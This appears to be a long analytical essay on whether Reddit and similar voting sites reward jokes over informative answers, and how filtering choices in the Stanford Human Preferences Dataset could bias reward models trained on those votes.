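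Zayats and Ostendorf claim less about jokes in their paper than Medvedev and colleagues suggest in their survey. They hypothesized that clever or humorous comments at the end of a discussion might be popular despite having few replies, and they gave a few examples that fit, including three from r/politics. They didn't label jokes or calculate an average error for them.

| Comment | Actual level | Circumstances only | With the comment and earlier text | With replies too |
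|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about the *Titanic*, told from the end of the ship still in the air | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A jibe at "chickenhawks" who talk tough while others do the fighting | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An old quip about people who use statistics as a drunk uses lampposts | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *Titanic* joke is sarcastic, since the commenter pretends to believe that the ship isn't sinking. The model couldn't predict its success from the comment alone, probably because it treated each comment as an unordered collection of words. It predicted the right level only when it also had the replies, which included the phrases "nice joke" and "accurate analogy". Even the replies to the other two contained too few clues.

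These examples are weak evidence about jokes in general. Level 7 is the highest level the model can predict, so any error on a level 7 comment must be an underestimate, whether or not the comment is funny. The examples were also chosen from comments that the model underestimated, which leaves out every joke it overestimated. The study of top comments has the same gap because it didn't count the jokes that failed.

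A model that uses reply counts to predict scores may underestimate jokes only because jokes get fewer replies per upvote. Suppose a joke and a careful answer both score 100, but the answer gets ten replies and the joke gets one. A model that associates many replies with high scores might predict 100 for the answer and 30 for the joke, underestimating the joke by 70 points. A proper test would leave out the replies, have people label jokes across the full range of scores, and compare the average errors for jokes and other comments.

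Zayats and Ostendorf offer some evidence linking laughter to higher scores. They gave the trained model imaginary r/politics threads in which a comment had a single one-word reply, and noted which replies made a bottom-level score least likely for that comment. The 300 strongest words included "LOL" and "hilarious", along with signs of agreement such as "Right" and some swearing. So comments that make people laugh tend to avoid the bottom level, but that level contains only comments with a score below 1, and a comment can avoid it and still score far below the top comments.

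### What scores well in humor subreddits

Nearly everyone in a joke subreddit is trying to be funny, and the scores show which attempts readers prefer. The two studies described here can show whether success in humor follows a pattern simple enough to predict, but not how a joke would do among serious answers, because they looked at posts rather than comments and their voters had come for entertainment.

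The content and timing of posts only weakly predicted their scores in r/ProgrammerHumor. In *What Makes Programmers Laugh?*, Kuutila, Rantala and colleagues (2024) collected 139,718 posts from 2014 to 2022 and used software to read the text inside images. A model based on individual words explained 10% of the variation in scores. A second model, based on topic, time, length and whether a post was an image, explained 8.1%.

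Many of the words that predicted high scores were names and web addresses of popular cartoonists and Twitter accounts, which the software had extracted from the images. These words were not funny in themselves. Many of the words that predicted low scores came from jokes that people had posted repeatedly, such as a screenshot of a stray test notification from Airbnb. A few early copies scored highly, but many later ones scored zero.

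This suggests that familiarity can hurt a joke, so running references may not be an easy way to get votes. But unlike a repost, a good running reference usually adapts the familiar line to a new situation. Kuutila and colleagues didn't measure how running references do in comments.

Two of the researchers also labeled 800 posts by theory of humor. The theories explain laughter as a feeling of superiority over someone (superiority theory), a response to broken expectations (incongruity theory) or a release of tension (relief theory). Posts that combined superiority and incongruity had the highest estimated scores. However, the comparison group consisted of spam and posts the labelers didn't understand, so the result shows mainly that recognizable jokes score higher than spam. The differences between theories are small compared with their margins of error, and all the labels together explained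 only 3.3% of the variation in scores. The labelers often disagreed about which theory applied. Their agreement was 0.54 for images and 0.44 for text, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Schneebeli studied a subreddit where people add funny captions to silent clips from television infomercials. She sorted all 361 posts from 2018 by how well the caption matched the clip. Posts with captions that described the clip averaged a score of 7,437, those with partial matches 8,933, and those with unrelated captions 11,523, as incongruity theory would predict. Posts about taboo subjects such as sex, death and addiction averaged 11,409, compared with 7,832 for the rest. Caption length made almost no difference to the score.

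But 17 of the clips appeared more than once with different captions, which allowed a fairer comparison. In the 12 sets where the captions differed in incongruity, the most incongruous caption won six times and the least incongruous won six times. Taboo captions won four sets and lost five. These numbers are too small to rule out a real preference for incongruity, but people may also save their strangest captions for the best clips. Incongruous captions would then have higher average scores partly because of the clips. Studies of comments face a similar risk, because a witty reply often depends on the remark it answers, and a remark that invites a good comeback may also attract more readers.

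### Does snark pay?

The evidence on snark is less direct. Goyal and colleagues studied whether prosocial (kind and cooperative) comments get more votes. For each subreddit and year, they took up to 2,500 comments from the top 5% of scores and an equal number from below the 70th percentile. Existing language models rated each comment for supportiveness, agreement and politeness. Because these ratings tend to be correlated, the researchers combined them into a single measure and tested whether it was associated with a high score.

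In most subreddits with a statistically significant result, prosocial comments had lower odds of a high score. This was true of 76.3% of them in 2016 and 82% in 2022. Combined with the number of subreddits showing the opposite, these percentages imply 45 of 59 subreddits in 2016 and 41 of 50 in 2022, or slightly more than half of all 80 subreddits in each year. But prosocial comments did much better than others in r/aww, r/pokemongo and r/science in 2016, and in r/photoshopbattles in 2022.

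A comment can get a low prosociality rating without being rude, so a link between low ratings and high scores doesn't show that Reddit rewards rudeness. The strawberry joke isn't supportive or polite, and neither is a plain statement of fact. Suppose a subreddit contains only 1,000 harmless jokes and 1,000 thank-you notes. If half of the jokes and a fifth of the notes score highly, the odds of a high score are 1 for jokes and 0.25 for notes. Kindness would appear to cut the odds by three-quarters, even though none of the comments are rude.

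Other results in the paper suggest that jokes do contribute to the pattern. Goyal and colleagues counted a comment as highly prosocial if its rating was more than one standard deviation above average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 16% of comments would reach that level. Fewer than 10% of the comments labeled as humor in 2016 did, though the share was between 10% and 25% in 2022. Timing could matter too. A comment like "Thanks, that worked!" is supportive and polite, but it often appears late and deep in a thread, where few people see it, and the regression didn't adjust for that.

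A study with better controls suggests that rudeness lowers scores. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a post's toxicity reduced its odds of a high score by about 5%. A post with a 25% chance of a high score would drop to about 24%. This result is for posts, and readers may react differently to a comeback in the comments. The software also measured toxicity, which includes open abuse but could miss polite mockery such as the brilliant-question remark.

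Insults sometimes reach the top. Of the 16,000 top comments that GPT-4o labeled, it marked 135 as "N/A", meaning that readers should have downvoted them. It cited offensive or derogatory language for 58 of these and a personal attack or harassment for another 25. Those 83 comments are about 0.5% of the total. This probably undercounts insults, because GPT-4o could label a funny insult as humor. It is an even poorer measure of snark, much of which contains no offensive words.

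Insults did better in Schneebeli's subreddit. The ten posts that contained cursing, name-calling or other derogatory language averaged 20,940, more than twice the overall average of 9,044. But one or two viral posts can dominate an average of ten, and four of the five most popular posts in the subreddit's history were from 2018. Moderators also reviewed every post before it appeared, so the insulting posts that readers saw may have been unusually good.

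Researchers could test the effect of sarcasm on scores more directly, because Reddit users often mark sarcastic comments with "/s" to keep readers from taking them literally. The SARC corpus collects comments marked this way. Their scores could be compared with those of sincere replies to the same parent comment, posted at about the same time. The results would apply mainly to sarcasm that writers think readers might miss, since they have little reason to mark it otherwise. The marker may also change the score, either by preventing angry downvotes or by spoiling the joke.

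## Short entertaining comments against long informative ones

A joke can fit on one line, while a careful answer often needs several paragraphs, so when the joke scores higher, readers may have voted for the humor, the brevity or both. People also tend to use words like "short", "concise" and "punchy" interchangeably, which makes it harder to work out what readers liked.

### One question, four replies

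Suppose someone writes, "My bread dough has been in a cold kitchen for two hours and hasn't risen. Guests arrive at seven. Can I save it?" Four people reply:

- The doorstop joke: "Congratulations on your new doorstop."
- The verdict: "It's dead. Totally dead. Dead yeast. Bin it."
- The oven tip: "It's probably just cold. Another hour in the oven with only the light on might save it."
- The Klondike story: 300 words about what cold does to yeast, and how gold prospectors kept their sourdough alive by carrying it under their coats.

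| Reply | Short | Concise | Punchy | Informative | Helpful | Entertaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop joke | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Verdict | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Oven tip | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Klondike story | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

A comment is *short* if it has few words and *concise* if it wastes none of them. The verdict is short but not concise, because it makes the same claim three times in eight words. The Klondike story is long but concise if every sentence adds something. A comment is *punchy* if it is short, informal and unhedged. The oven tip is short but not punchy, because "probably" and "might" hedge it.

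*Informativeness* requires content that is relevant and correct. The verdict would be informative if the yeast were dead, but two hours in a cold kitchen usually only slows yeast down. *Helpfulness* depends on the person who asked. The Klondike story explains why the dough hasn't risen, but the baker still has to work out what to do before seven. The story has *entertainment value* even though it contains no joke.

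A researcher who measures only length would put the joke, the verdict and the oven tip in the same group. If short comments then turned out to score well, any of the three could be the reason, and a reward model would learn something different from each. From the oven tip it could learn to get to the point, and from the verdict it could learn to sound certain. (GPT-4o's "concise" label for high-scoring comments has the same problem, since it could fit a joke as easily as a tip.)

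### How reading time affects votes

People can read a one-line joke with almost no effort, but a long answer takes work, so many will skip it. This alone can give the joke a higher score. In the following example, all the numbers are invented and nobody downvotes.

| | Joke | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who scroll past | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who read it to the end | 90% | 20% |
| Readers | 1,800 | 400 |
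| Share of readers who upvote | 5% | 15% |
| Upvotes | 90 | 60 |

The informative answer pleases three times as large a share of its readers as the joke does, but it scores 30 votes lower because fewer people read it. A preference pair based on these scores would label the joke "preferred".

A comment's upvotes equal the number of people who come across it, times the share who read it, times the share of readers who upvote it. Because the joke gets 4.5 times as many readers as the answer, the answer needs upvotes from 4.5 times as large a share of its readers as the joke does, or 22.5%, to match the joke's total. It would also match that total if its upvote rate stayed at 15% but 30% of the people who came across it finished reading it.

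The crowd might still prefer the joke, because those who finish 300 words about yeast are mostly people who care about yeast. Suppose only 2% of the 1,600 people who skipped the answer would have upvoted it if they had read it. If all 2,000 people read both comments, the answer would get 92 upvotes and the joke 100, so the joke would win even without its advantage in reading time. At 3%, the answer would win by 108 to 100.

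Readers may also upvote the apparent effort in six tidy paragraphs without finishing them. In the example, 31 such votes would put the answer ahead.

Public collections of Reddit comments include scores but not how many people read each comment, so researchers can't replace these invented percentages with real ones. Some of the advantage of short comments is also real, because the baker has guests coming and would rather read 17 words than 300.

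### Length and awards on Reddit

There is little direct evidence on length. Jaech et al. and Horne et al. both included length in their models of comment scores but grouped it with other features, so their results don't isolate its effect. The most detailed figures come from a bachelor's thesis about awards, which Reddit users could buy for comments they especially liked.

Hagen (2021), in *Thanks for the gold, kind stranger!*, tried to predict which comments would receive a silver, gold or platinum award. The data cover about 112 million comments from November and December 2018, of which 115,951 (one in 969) received an award. Hagen combined these with an equal number of randomly chosen comments that received none and fitted a model with 24 features, such as the time of day, the author's average score on other comments and the comment's length, but none that measured what the comment said.

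The model reached an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Two of its most influential features were a comment's length in characters and the difference between that length and the subreddit's average, and on both, shorter comments had higher predicted odds of an award. Taken at face value, their coefficients imply that if two comments in the same subreddit differ only in length, an extra 100 characters reduces the odds of an award by about 40%.

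This can't hold at all lengths. By the same arithmetic, an extra 1,000 characters would divide the odds by about 166, but some communities known for long comments gave awards more often than the site as a whole. In r/AskHistorians, which Hagen says has a minimum length, about 4.1 comments per 1,000 received an award, compared with 3.3 in r/WritingPrompts, 1.5 in r/AskReddit and about 1 across the site. Many of the users with the most awards per comment also wrote at length.

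The ten most heavily awarded comments were typically either fairly long or very short. If readers like both extremes, a model with a constant effect per character will mispredict scores for at least one of them. The features also had very different scales, from yes-or-no values to times in milliseconds, and the thesis doesn't mention rescaling them. The size of a coefficient is therefore a poor guide to a feature's importance, and the fit may be unreliable.

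Hagen suggests that people prefer short and "potentially witty" comments, but didn't measure wit. The comment with the most awards, 92, was a one-line joke about angling for gold and getting 74 silvers instead. But the top ten also included a long joke about three men who find a lamp in the woods. Hagen also says readers may prefer funny comments to be short and informative ones to be long, which a single average for all comments would hide.

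Awards also differ from votes as a measure of approval. A score combines everyone's upvotes and downvotes, whereas an award costs money or coins, needs only one giver and has no negative counterpart. A comment that one person loved and a hundred people disliked could have an award and a terrible score. Awarded comments do tend to be popular, with an average score of about 659 compared with 7 for all comments, partly because more people had seen them. The thesis is therefore only weak evidence that short comments get more votes, and it isn't evidence that jokes do.

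### Slashdot's labels for funny and informative comments

Since at least 1999, the technology news site Slashdot has asked some of its readers to record why they approve of a comment. Its software occasionally makes a regular reader a moderator, with five points to use within three days. The moderator uses a point by labeling a comment. "Informative", "Insightful" and "Funny" each raise the comment's score by one, while labels such as "Offtopic" lower it by one. Scores run from −1 to 5.

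According to Slashdot's *Moderation and Metamoderation*, an informative comment adds new information, while an insightful one makes readers think, perhaps through an analogy they hadn't considered. Slashdot tells moderators to choose "Funny" only for comments they find funny, not for every attempt at humor.

Slashdot changed its position on whether funny comments should be rewarded. In *Slashdot Moderation*, the site's founder, Rob Malda, writing as CmdrTaco (1999), listed new information, clear writing and being "maybe amusing" among the things that make a comment good. By June 2003, according to the site's FAQ, "Funny" labels did nothing for a user's karma, the record of how well their comments had done. The explanation given was "You have to be smart, not just a smart-ass." A later version of the FAQ lists funny comments, along with intelligent and informative ones, as a way to improve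 karma.

Under the 2003 rule, a joke could still reach a score of 5 and appear beside the best informative comments, but writers had less reason to post one. A joke could even lower its author's karma while its score rose. Three "Funny" labels and one "Offtopic" would raise the score by two points, but only the "Offtopic" would affect karma. A moderator who wanted to reward a funny writer therefore had a reason to choose "Insightful" instead. It is unknown how often moderators did this, but the label on a vote may not show what the voter thought.

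The moderation guide also suggests that its writers thought jokes could collect too many votes. Its example of an "Overrated" comment is a knock-knock joke with a score of 5. The guide explains that several moderators probably saw the joke at nearly the same time and together raised its score higher than it deserved.

### How far the labels overlap

Different Slashdot moderators can label the same comment "Funny" and "Informative", and counting such comments would show how often the two values coincide. In *Evaluating Humour Features on Web Comments*, Reyes, Potthast and colleagues (2010) used 1,068,953 labeled Slashdot comments on articles from 2006 to 2008 to study whether software could recognize funny comments. They put each comment in a single class, so their class counts don't show this overlap. The funny class contained 159,153 comments, or 15%.

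Reyes and colleagues gave their software features that had helped it recognize one-liners, such as sexual terms and words with several meanings, and added slang and emoticons. With equal numbers of comments in each class, the best model distinguished funny comments from informative ones 58.3% of the time and from insightful ones 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The features may be bad at detecting humor in comments, so these results don't show that funny and informative comments are much alike. The features distinguished funny Slashdot comments from hotel reviews only about 74% of the time, even though the two also differ in subject and setting. *humor is hard* (2006), a blog post by a language-processing researcher who had tried a similar experiment, also reports that funny comments were among the hardest to classify. It is still unknown how often moderators find the same comment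 both funny and informative.

### Why long comments did better on Slashdot

In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) analyzed 489,948 Slashdot comments from the summer of 2003. Very long comments scored about 0.27 points higher than medium-length ones, and very short comments scored 0.29 points lower. Lampe and Resnick had expected that readers might dislike both extremes. They adjusted for each comment's starting score, its author's karma, whether it was posted early or late, and whether it replied directly to the story.

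The odds of receiving any label were also about 2.4 times as high for very long comments as for medium-length ones, which suggests that reading time doesn't always hold long comments back. But the cutoff for "very long" was 1,089 characters, or around 180 words, so many of these comments took only a minute to read.

Unlike Reddit's voters, Slashdot's moderators have few points to use and are instructed to search for good comments and promote them. The rule against karma for jokes was also in force that summer, which may have encouraged people to write something more substantial.

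The low scores of very short comments are weak evidence about jokes. The 65-character cutoff captures many one-liners, but also comments that just say "First post!", a fad that moderators routinely marked down as off-topic. Lampe and Resnick didn't report results by label, so short jokes could have done well while other short comments lowered the average.

### Helpful votes for funny reviews on Steam

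Steam, an online store for computer games, has separate buttons for marking a customer's review as helpful or funny. According to Steamworks' *User Reviews*, whether a review appears on a game's store page depends on how many users find it helpful. If readers used the buttons as intended, they would mark jokes as funny and useful reviews as helpful, and the useful reviews would appear first.

Valve, the company that runs Steam, used to sort user reviews by helpful votes but decided that this wasn't working well enough. In a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Steam updates its User Reviews with a new AI-powered Helpfulness System*, it said that many players were using reviews to share jokes and memes. Valve doesn't seem to have published figures on how many helpful votes the jokes received. But on a page with plenty of reviews, it would hardly need to push jokes down if readers gave helpful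 votes only to useful reviews. This suggests that some people click "helpful" on a joke even when they could click "funny".

In August 2024, Valve began testing a new order for user reviews on Steam. Steam now places one-word reviews, pictures made of keyboard characters, and reviews that consist mainly of memes or in-jokes behind the others (GamingOnLinux, 2024). Valve finds them by combining user reports, human moderators and machine learning, according to PC Gamer's *Steam's new 'Helpfulness' system for user reviews is here*. It doesn't delete these reviews or exclude them from a game's overall rating, and users can switch the new order off.

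In the statement quoted in heise's *Steam*, Valve accepts that jokes bring joy to people who already own a game, but says they don't help people who are deciding whether to buy it. Reddit's readers are split in a similar way. Most people who read the dough thread have no dough to save, so they lose nothing if the joke ranks above the oven tip.

The new sort order groups very short reviews and jokes together as one problem, although a single word such as "Crashes" could be more informative to a buyer than a paragraph of in-jokes. People also write funny reviews for reasons other than votes. Windows Central's *Steam users spot leaked new helpfulness system* attributes the recent growth in joke reviews to Steam Points, a currency that users can spend on awards for each other's reviews.

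### Comparing scores with ratings of informativeness

None of the large studies of Reddit scores by Jaech, Fang, Zayats, Horne, Goyal and their colleagues had people rate how informative comments were across the full range of scores. Such ratings would show directly how often votes and informativeness diverge. Lu came closer by asking whether the advice could work, but only for four versions of one reply.

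Lampe and Resnick proposed a related test, asking a random sample of Slashdot users what score each comment deserved. The test would reveal errors in the moderation system, but not whether users cared more about information or amusement.

A study of Reddit would need raters who know the subject well enough to catch a confident mistake like the verdict on the dough. They would rate how much relevant, correct information each comment contained without seeing its score, while a separate group rated how much they enjoyed it. The researchers could then compare pairs of comments from the same thread and check how often the higher-scoring one was also more informative. If the answer were 60%, votes would predict informativeness better than chance, but the less informative comment would still score higher in four pairs out of ten. The enjoyment ratings would show whether entertainment explained those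 cases.

### When a vote for a joke is reasonable

The same sentence can be both funny and informative. Reyes and colleagues give an example from a Slashdot argument about sales of two rival disc formats, HD-DVD and Blu-ray. Someone had mocked the idea of predicting the winner from a single data point. The reply sarcastically asked whether six months of data was a single data point, then pointed out that the sales figures covered that whole period. Moderators labeled the reply "Funny", but it also corrected a factual mistake. A Reddit reader who upvoted a comment like this could be rewarding the correction, the sarcasm or both.

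Humor can also get more people to read an answer. Suppose the long answer in the reading-time example opened with a good joke, and the share of people who finished it rose from 20% to 35%. It would then have 700 readers instead of 400. If 15% of them still upvoted it, it would get 105 votes, more than the one-line joke's 90, even though the opening joke added no information.

A joke may be what the asker needs. If someone asks about dough that can't be saved, a joke about using the loaf as a doorstop could cheer them up more than an explanation of yeast. It could also feel like mockery, and other readers' upvotes don't show how the asker took it. Someone asking about a medical symptom is less likely to welcome a joke.

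When a reader upvotes a joke because it is funny, the vote is accurate evidence that someone enjoyed the comment. A developer would be mistaken to treat it as evidence that the comment helped the person who asked.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, someone searched Google for a way to stop cheese from sliding off pizza. Google's AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of nontoxic glue into the sauce. People soon traced the idea to a Reddit comment from about eleven years earlier, in which a user recommended Elmer's glue and said it would add a unique flavor.

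The comment works as a joke because it looks like good advice. It names a product, gives a quantity and explains why the method should work, so it would score highly on a measure of informativeness that counted specific details. Readers know people don't eat glue, so they recognize the joke, but the summary presented the suggestion as a serious tip.

This case resulted from retrieval, though it is sometimes confused with the worry about training on votes. AI Overviews finds web pages that match a search and has a language model summarize them. Google's search system found the comment, and the language model summarized it as if it were sincere. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, later acknowledged that some summaries had drawn on sarcastic or trolling posts in discussion forums.

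If a reward model gives jokes high scores, a policy trained to maximize those scores might write new jokes for people who wanted answers, even if it never searched the web. This would be a different problem from that of the glue summary, which repeated one old joke as if it were serious.

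## How Reddit votes are turned into preference datasets

To turn Reddit votes into training data for a reward model, a developer has to choose subreddits, decide which comments to compare, and account for the extra time earlier comments have had to collect votes. Each choice affects how many jokes are in the dataset and how often they are labeled as the preferred comment. The best-documented example is the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built from 18 subreddits.

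### The 18 subreddits

Stanford chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts usually ask a question or give an instruction, and where readers were expected to value helpful responses. Comments also needed some basis in fact, which made subreddits like r/askscience suitable but ruled out those like r/AskAmericans, where people mostly describe their own experience. The pairs break down by subject as follows.

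| Subject | Subreddits | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | r/AskCulinary, r/AskBaking | 98,014 | 25.4% |
| Science and scholarship | r/AskAcademia, r/AskAnthropology, r/AskHistorians, r/askphilosophy, r/AskPhysics, r/askscience, r/AskSocialScience | 81,360 | 21.1% |
| Engineering and cars | r/AskEngineers, r/AskCarGuys | 66,391 | 17.2% |
| Professional advice | r/AskDocs, r/AskHR, r/AskVet, r/legaladvice | 43,531 | 11.3% |
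| Debate | r/changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| Fictional worlds | r/AskScienceFiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| Simple explanations | r/explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |

*COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes these as largely "knowledge-seeking subreddits", which fits most of the table. The exceptions are r/changemyview and r/AskScienceFiction, which together supply about a fifth of the pairs. People go to r/changemyview to have their opinions challenged, so a high score there may mean that a comment was persuasive. In r/AskScienceFiction, people discuss fictional worlds as if they were real, and answering well is partly a game.

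### Which comments qualify

Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than 1,000 top posts from a subreddit, so Stanford started with each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and searched for 25 similar posts to each. This gave up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. Posts needed a score of at least 10. Stanford took at most 50 comments from each post, excluding those by the asker, moderators and deleted accounts. Each comment needed a score of at least 2, which by Stanford's count means at least one more upvote than downvotes.

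The minimum score removes jokes that scored poorly. Suppose five people post jokes in a baking thread, four get no votes, and the fifth scores 80. Only the fifth can appear in SHP, so a reward model can't learn from this thread that most of the jokes failed. The minimum removes weak answers too, but if jokes vary more in score than answers do, it makes jokes look better than they are.

Starting with popular posts may also favor jokes, because these posts probably reached more people who didn't need an answer. But SHP includes only top-level comments, which excludes comebacks to other people's comments.

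A successful comment can appear in many preference pairs. Fifty comments form 1,225 possible pairs, and a late joke that outscored the other 49 would be the preferred comment in 49 of them. Developers can limit this repetition. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to training language models on preferences, uses at most five pairs per post, and only pairs in which one score is more than twice the other.

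The second filter could change how often jokes win. Suppose jokes win 40 of 100 pairs and answers win 60, but jokes tend to win by more, so 30 wins of each kind pass the filter. Jokes would then win half of the remaining pairs. If answers tend to win by more, the filter would have the opposite effect.

### The later comment has to win

SHP includes a pair of comments only if the one with the higher score was posted later, because it then scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. Kumar and colleagues adopted the same rule for ComPRed, their dataset of preferences from different Reddit communities.

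One line of Stanford's documentation reverses the rule, saying the preferred comment was written "no later than" the other. The rest of the documentation contradicts that line, including the record from the raspberry thread. A fuller version of that record was published with *SHP-2*, a 2023 expansion of the dataset. It shows that the enzyme answer, which scored 340, was written two seconds after a comment about raspberry stains on a dress, which scored 166. A developer who followed the misprint would keep the pairs that Stanford meant to drop.

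The rule's effect on jokes can be inferred from its logic, though this is not a measured result. Suppose a joke and an answer appear in the same thread.

| Joke | Answer | Result in SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 3, 900 points | Minute 50, 300 points | Pair dropped |
| Minute 3, 100 points | Minute 50, 300 points | Answer preferred |
| Minute 50, 900 points | Minute 3, 300 points | Joke preferred |
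| Minute 50, 100 points | Minute 3, 300 points | Pair dropped |

In SHP, a joke can be preferred only over comments posted before it, so a joke that is the first comment in its thread can never be preferred. If it also finishes with the highest score, it doesn't appear in the dataset at all, because no later comment outscored it.

How much this matters depends on how often jokes come first. Let $f$ be the share of joke-answer pairs in which the joke came first, $w_1$ the chance that a joke wins when it came first, and $w_2$ the chance that it wins when it came second. Then

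$$\text{joke win rate in SHP} = \frac{(1-f)\,w_2}{(1-f)\,w_2 + f\,(1-w_1)}$$

The numerator counts late jokes that beat earlier answers, and the denominator adds late answers that beat earlier jokes. The numbers below are invented.

| Readers' taste | Joke came first | Wins when first | Wins when second | Wins in all pairs | Wins in SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like both equally | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
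| Like both equally | 70% | 80% | 20% | 62% | 30% |
| Prefer jokes | 50% | 90% | 35% | 63% | 78% |
| Prefer jokes | 70% | 90% | 35% | 74% | 60% |

SHP keeps a pair of comments only if the later one scored higher. If readers like jokes and answers equally, a joke's win rate against answers therefore equals the share of pairs in which the joke was posted second. If jokes are posted first 70% of the time, they win only 30% of the pairs SHP keeps, and a reward model trained on those pairs would learn to give jokes lower scores even though readers like them just as much.

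The rule can also exaggerate a real preference for jokes. For example, readers might prefer jokes enough that a late joke overtakes an earlier answer 35% of the time, while a late answer overtakes an earlier joke only 10% of the time. If either kind of comment is equally likely to come first, jokes would win 63% of all pairs but 78% of the pairs in SHP.

Still, the rule separates two cases that look almost the same in the unfiltered pairs. When readers are indifferent but jokes tend to come early, jokes win 62% of all pairs and 30% of the pairs in SHP. When readers prefer jokes but post them no earlier than answers, jokes win 63% of all pairs and 78% of the pairs in SHP. The rule overshoots in both cases.

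Researchers could test this reasoning with SHP, because each record gives the number of seconds between the two comments. When comments arrive only a few seconds apart, neither has much of a head start and their order is close to random, so the rule should drop joke wins and answer wins at about the same rate. Researchers could label the jokes without seeing the scores, then check whether jokes win less often as the gap grows. They would need to compare similar threads, because comments that arrive seconds apart come mostly from busy threads.

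Researchers could also rebuild many of the dropped pairs, because every record includes both comments' IDs, times and scores. If the 900-point joke beat an even earlier comment, and the 300-point answer appears in some other pair, the files contain enough to compare the joke with the answer. Only comments that appear in no pair would have to come from an archive of Reddit threads. With the rebuilt pairs, researchers could measure how often jokes come first and how often they win in each position, instead of making up the percentages.

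### Jokes that moderators delete

Choosing question subreddits probably reduces the number of jokes, because more people come for answers and some moderators delete anything else. Kumar and colleagues note that r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with cited sources, while r/History has no such rule. A one-line joke would break the r/AskHistorians rule.

Suppose 20% of the top-level comments in a subreddit are jokes, and moderators delete nine out of ten of them before anyone collects the data. Jokes would then make up 2.4% of the remaining comments. If researchers formed every possible pair, the share of pairs with one joke and one serious comment would fall from 32% to 4.8%.

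The surviving jokes would also be unusual, because moderators are more likely to spare a joke that comes with an answer, like the tip about chilling onions, than one that ignores the question. If these jokes win most of their pairs, the reward model may give high rewards to jokes in general, including the kind that moderators delete.

Deleted jokes can't appear in the dataset, even as the lower-scoring comment in a pair. A model trained on a subreddit with no jokes therefore has no examples of readers rejecting them, and to judge a joke about a medical symptom, it must rely on what it learned elsewhere. This may not work well, since Stanford warns that a model trained on one subreddit, such as one about cooking, predicts votes poorly in an unrelated one, such as one about cars.

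The overall effect of moderation on SHP is unclear. Stanford's documentation describes the subreddits as well-moderated, with policies against harassment and bigotry, but doesn't specify which ones remove jokes. r/AskHistorians supplies less than 1% of the pairs. Even if moderators in r/askscience, r/AskAnthropology and r/AskSocialScience also deleted every joke, the four subreddits together would account for only 6.8%. r/AskCulinary, r/AskBaking and r/AskEngineers supply 42%, so their treatment of jokes matters much more.

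### How much of SHP-2 comes from StackExchange

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* (2023) expanded the dataset to 4.8 million pairs, more than 12 times the original number. The new data came partly from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. *SHP-2* covers 70 subreddits and 59 StackExchange sites.

StackExchange therefore accounts for 46% of the communities, but its share of the pairs could be quite different. The documentation doesn't give a count for each source, but Stanford NLP stores the Reddit and StackExchange data in separate folders, so a developer could count the pairs in each. This would be worth doing before training, because a random sample like the 500,000 pairs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) has roughly the same mix as the full dataset.

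StackExchange pairs probably contain fewer jokes than Reddit pairs. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) reports that the network removes posts that are overly subjective, argumentative or likely to generate discussion rather than answers. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that StackExchange has relatively few extremely short replies, possibly because of strict moderation, and that longer replies tend to get more upvotes. Neither result measures humor, but a site with few very short replies is likely to have few one-liners.

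Stanford's score requirements are also looser for StackExchange, where an answer can have a negative score. A joke that readers voted down can therefore be the losing answer in a pair, which can't happen in the Reddit data. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) notes that earlier answers on Stack Overflow also accumulate votes by being there longer, so the reason for Stanford's timing rule and the risk for early jokes are the same as on Reddit.

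Strict moderation doesn't remove everything entertaining. In an example record from *SHP-2*, someone on the Academia site asks how to respond if an author asks whether they anonymously reviewed the author's paper. One answer says it is fine to tell the truth and mentions authors who later thanked their reviewer by name. Another, posted more than six hours later, tells how the physicist Howard Percy Robertson reviewed a paper by Einstein. The journal rejected the paper, Einstein never published there again, and as far as anyone knows, Robertson never told him he was the reviewer.

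The story scored 5 and the direct answer scored 2, so the record marks the story as preferred. The story contains some advice, since the asker could follow Robertson's example and say nothing. But it is also more entertaining than the direct answer, which may be why it scored higher.

### What the label means

Stanford treats the label as a measure of helpfulness but acknowledges that the preferred response isn't necessarily more factual. It also warns that the result might be different if people voted without seeing a comment's current score. The documentation doesn't mention that people might upvote a comment because it amused them.

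Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, described the votes differently, using SHP for a task they called "helpful response generation". In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they tested a way to train reward models and policies with fewer computing resources by updating a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They trained a reward model on SHP, used it to train a policy, and then asked a larger language model, PaLM 2 L, to compare the policy's answers with a baseline model's.

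According to the paper's main text, PaLM 2 L chose the more helpful answer. But in the prompt in the appendix, its task was to predict which answer Reddit readers were more likely to upvote. The prompt included the explanation that people often upvote responses for their helpfulness and relevance or for "how interesting and entertaining the response is".

The fully trained policy beat the baseline in 63.0% of these comparisons, and the version trained with fewer resources did so in 61.3%. Both results measure predicted popularity, although they appear under the heading "Helpfulness". A policy could have improved its win rate by giving better advice, by becoming more entertaining, or both. Sidahmed and colleagues found that PaLM 2 L's judgments agreed with human ones 77.2% of the time for summaries and 90.7% for harmlessness, but they reported no agreement figure for SHP.

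The prompt shows that these researchers, who were using SHP as helpfulness data, expected Reddit users to upvote some comments for being entertaining. It is weaker evidence of why Reddit users vote, and it did not affect the reward model, which learned from the SHP labels alone.

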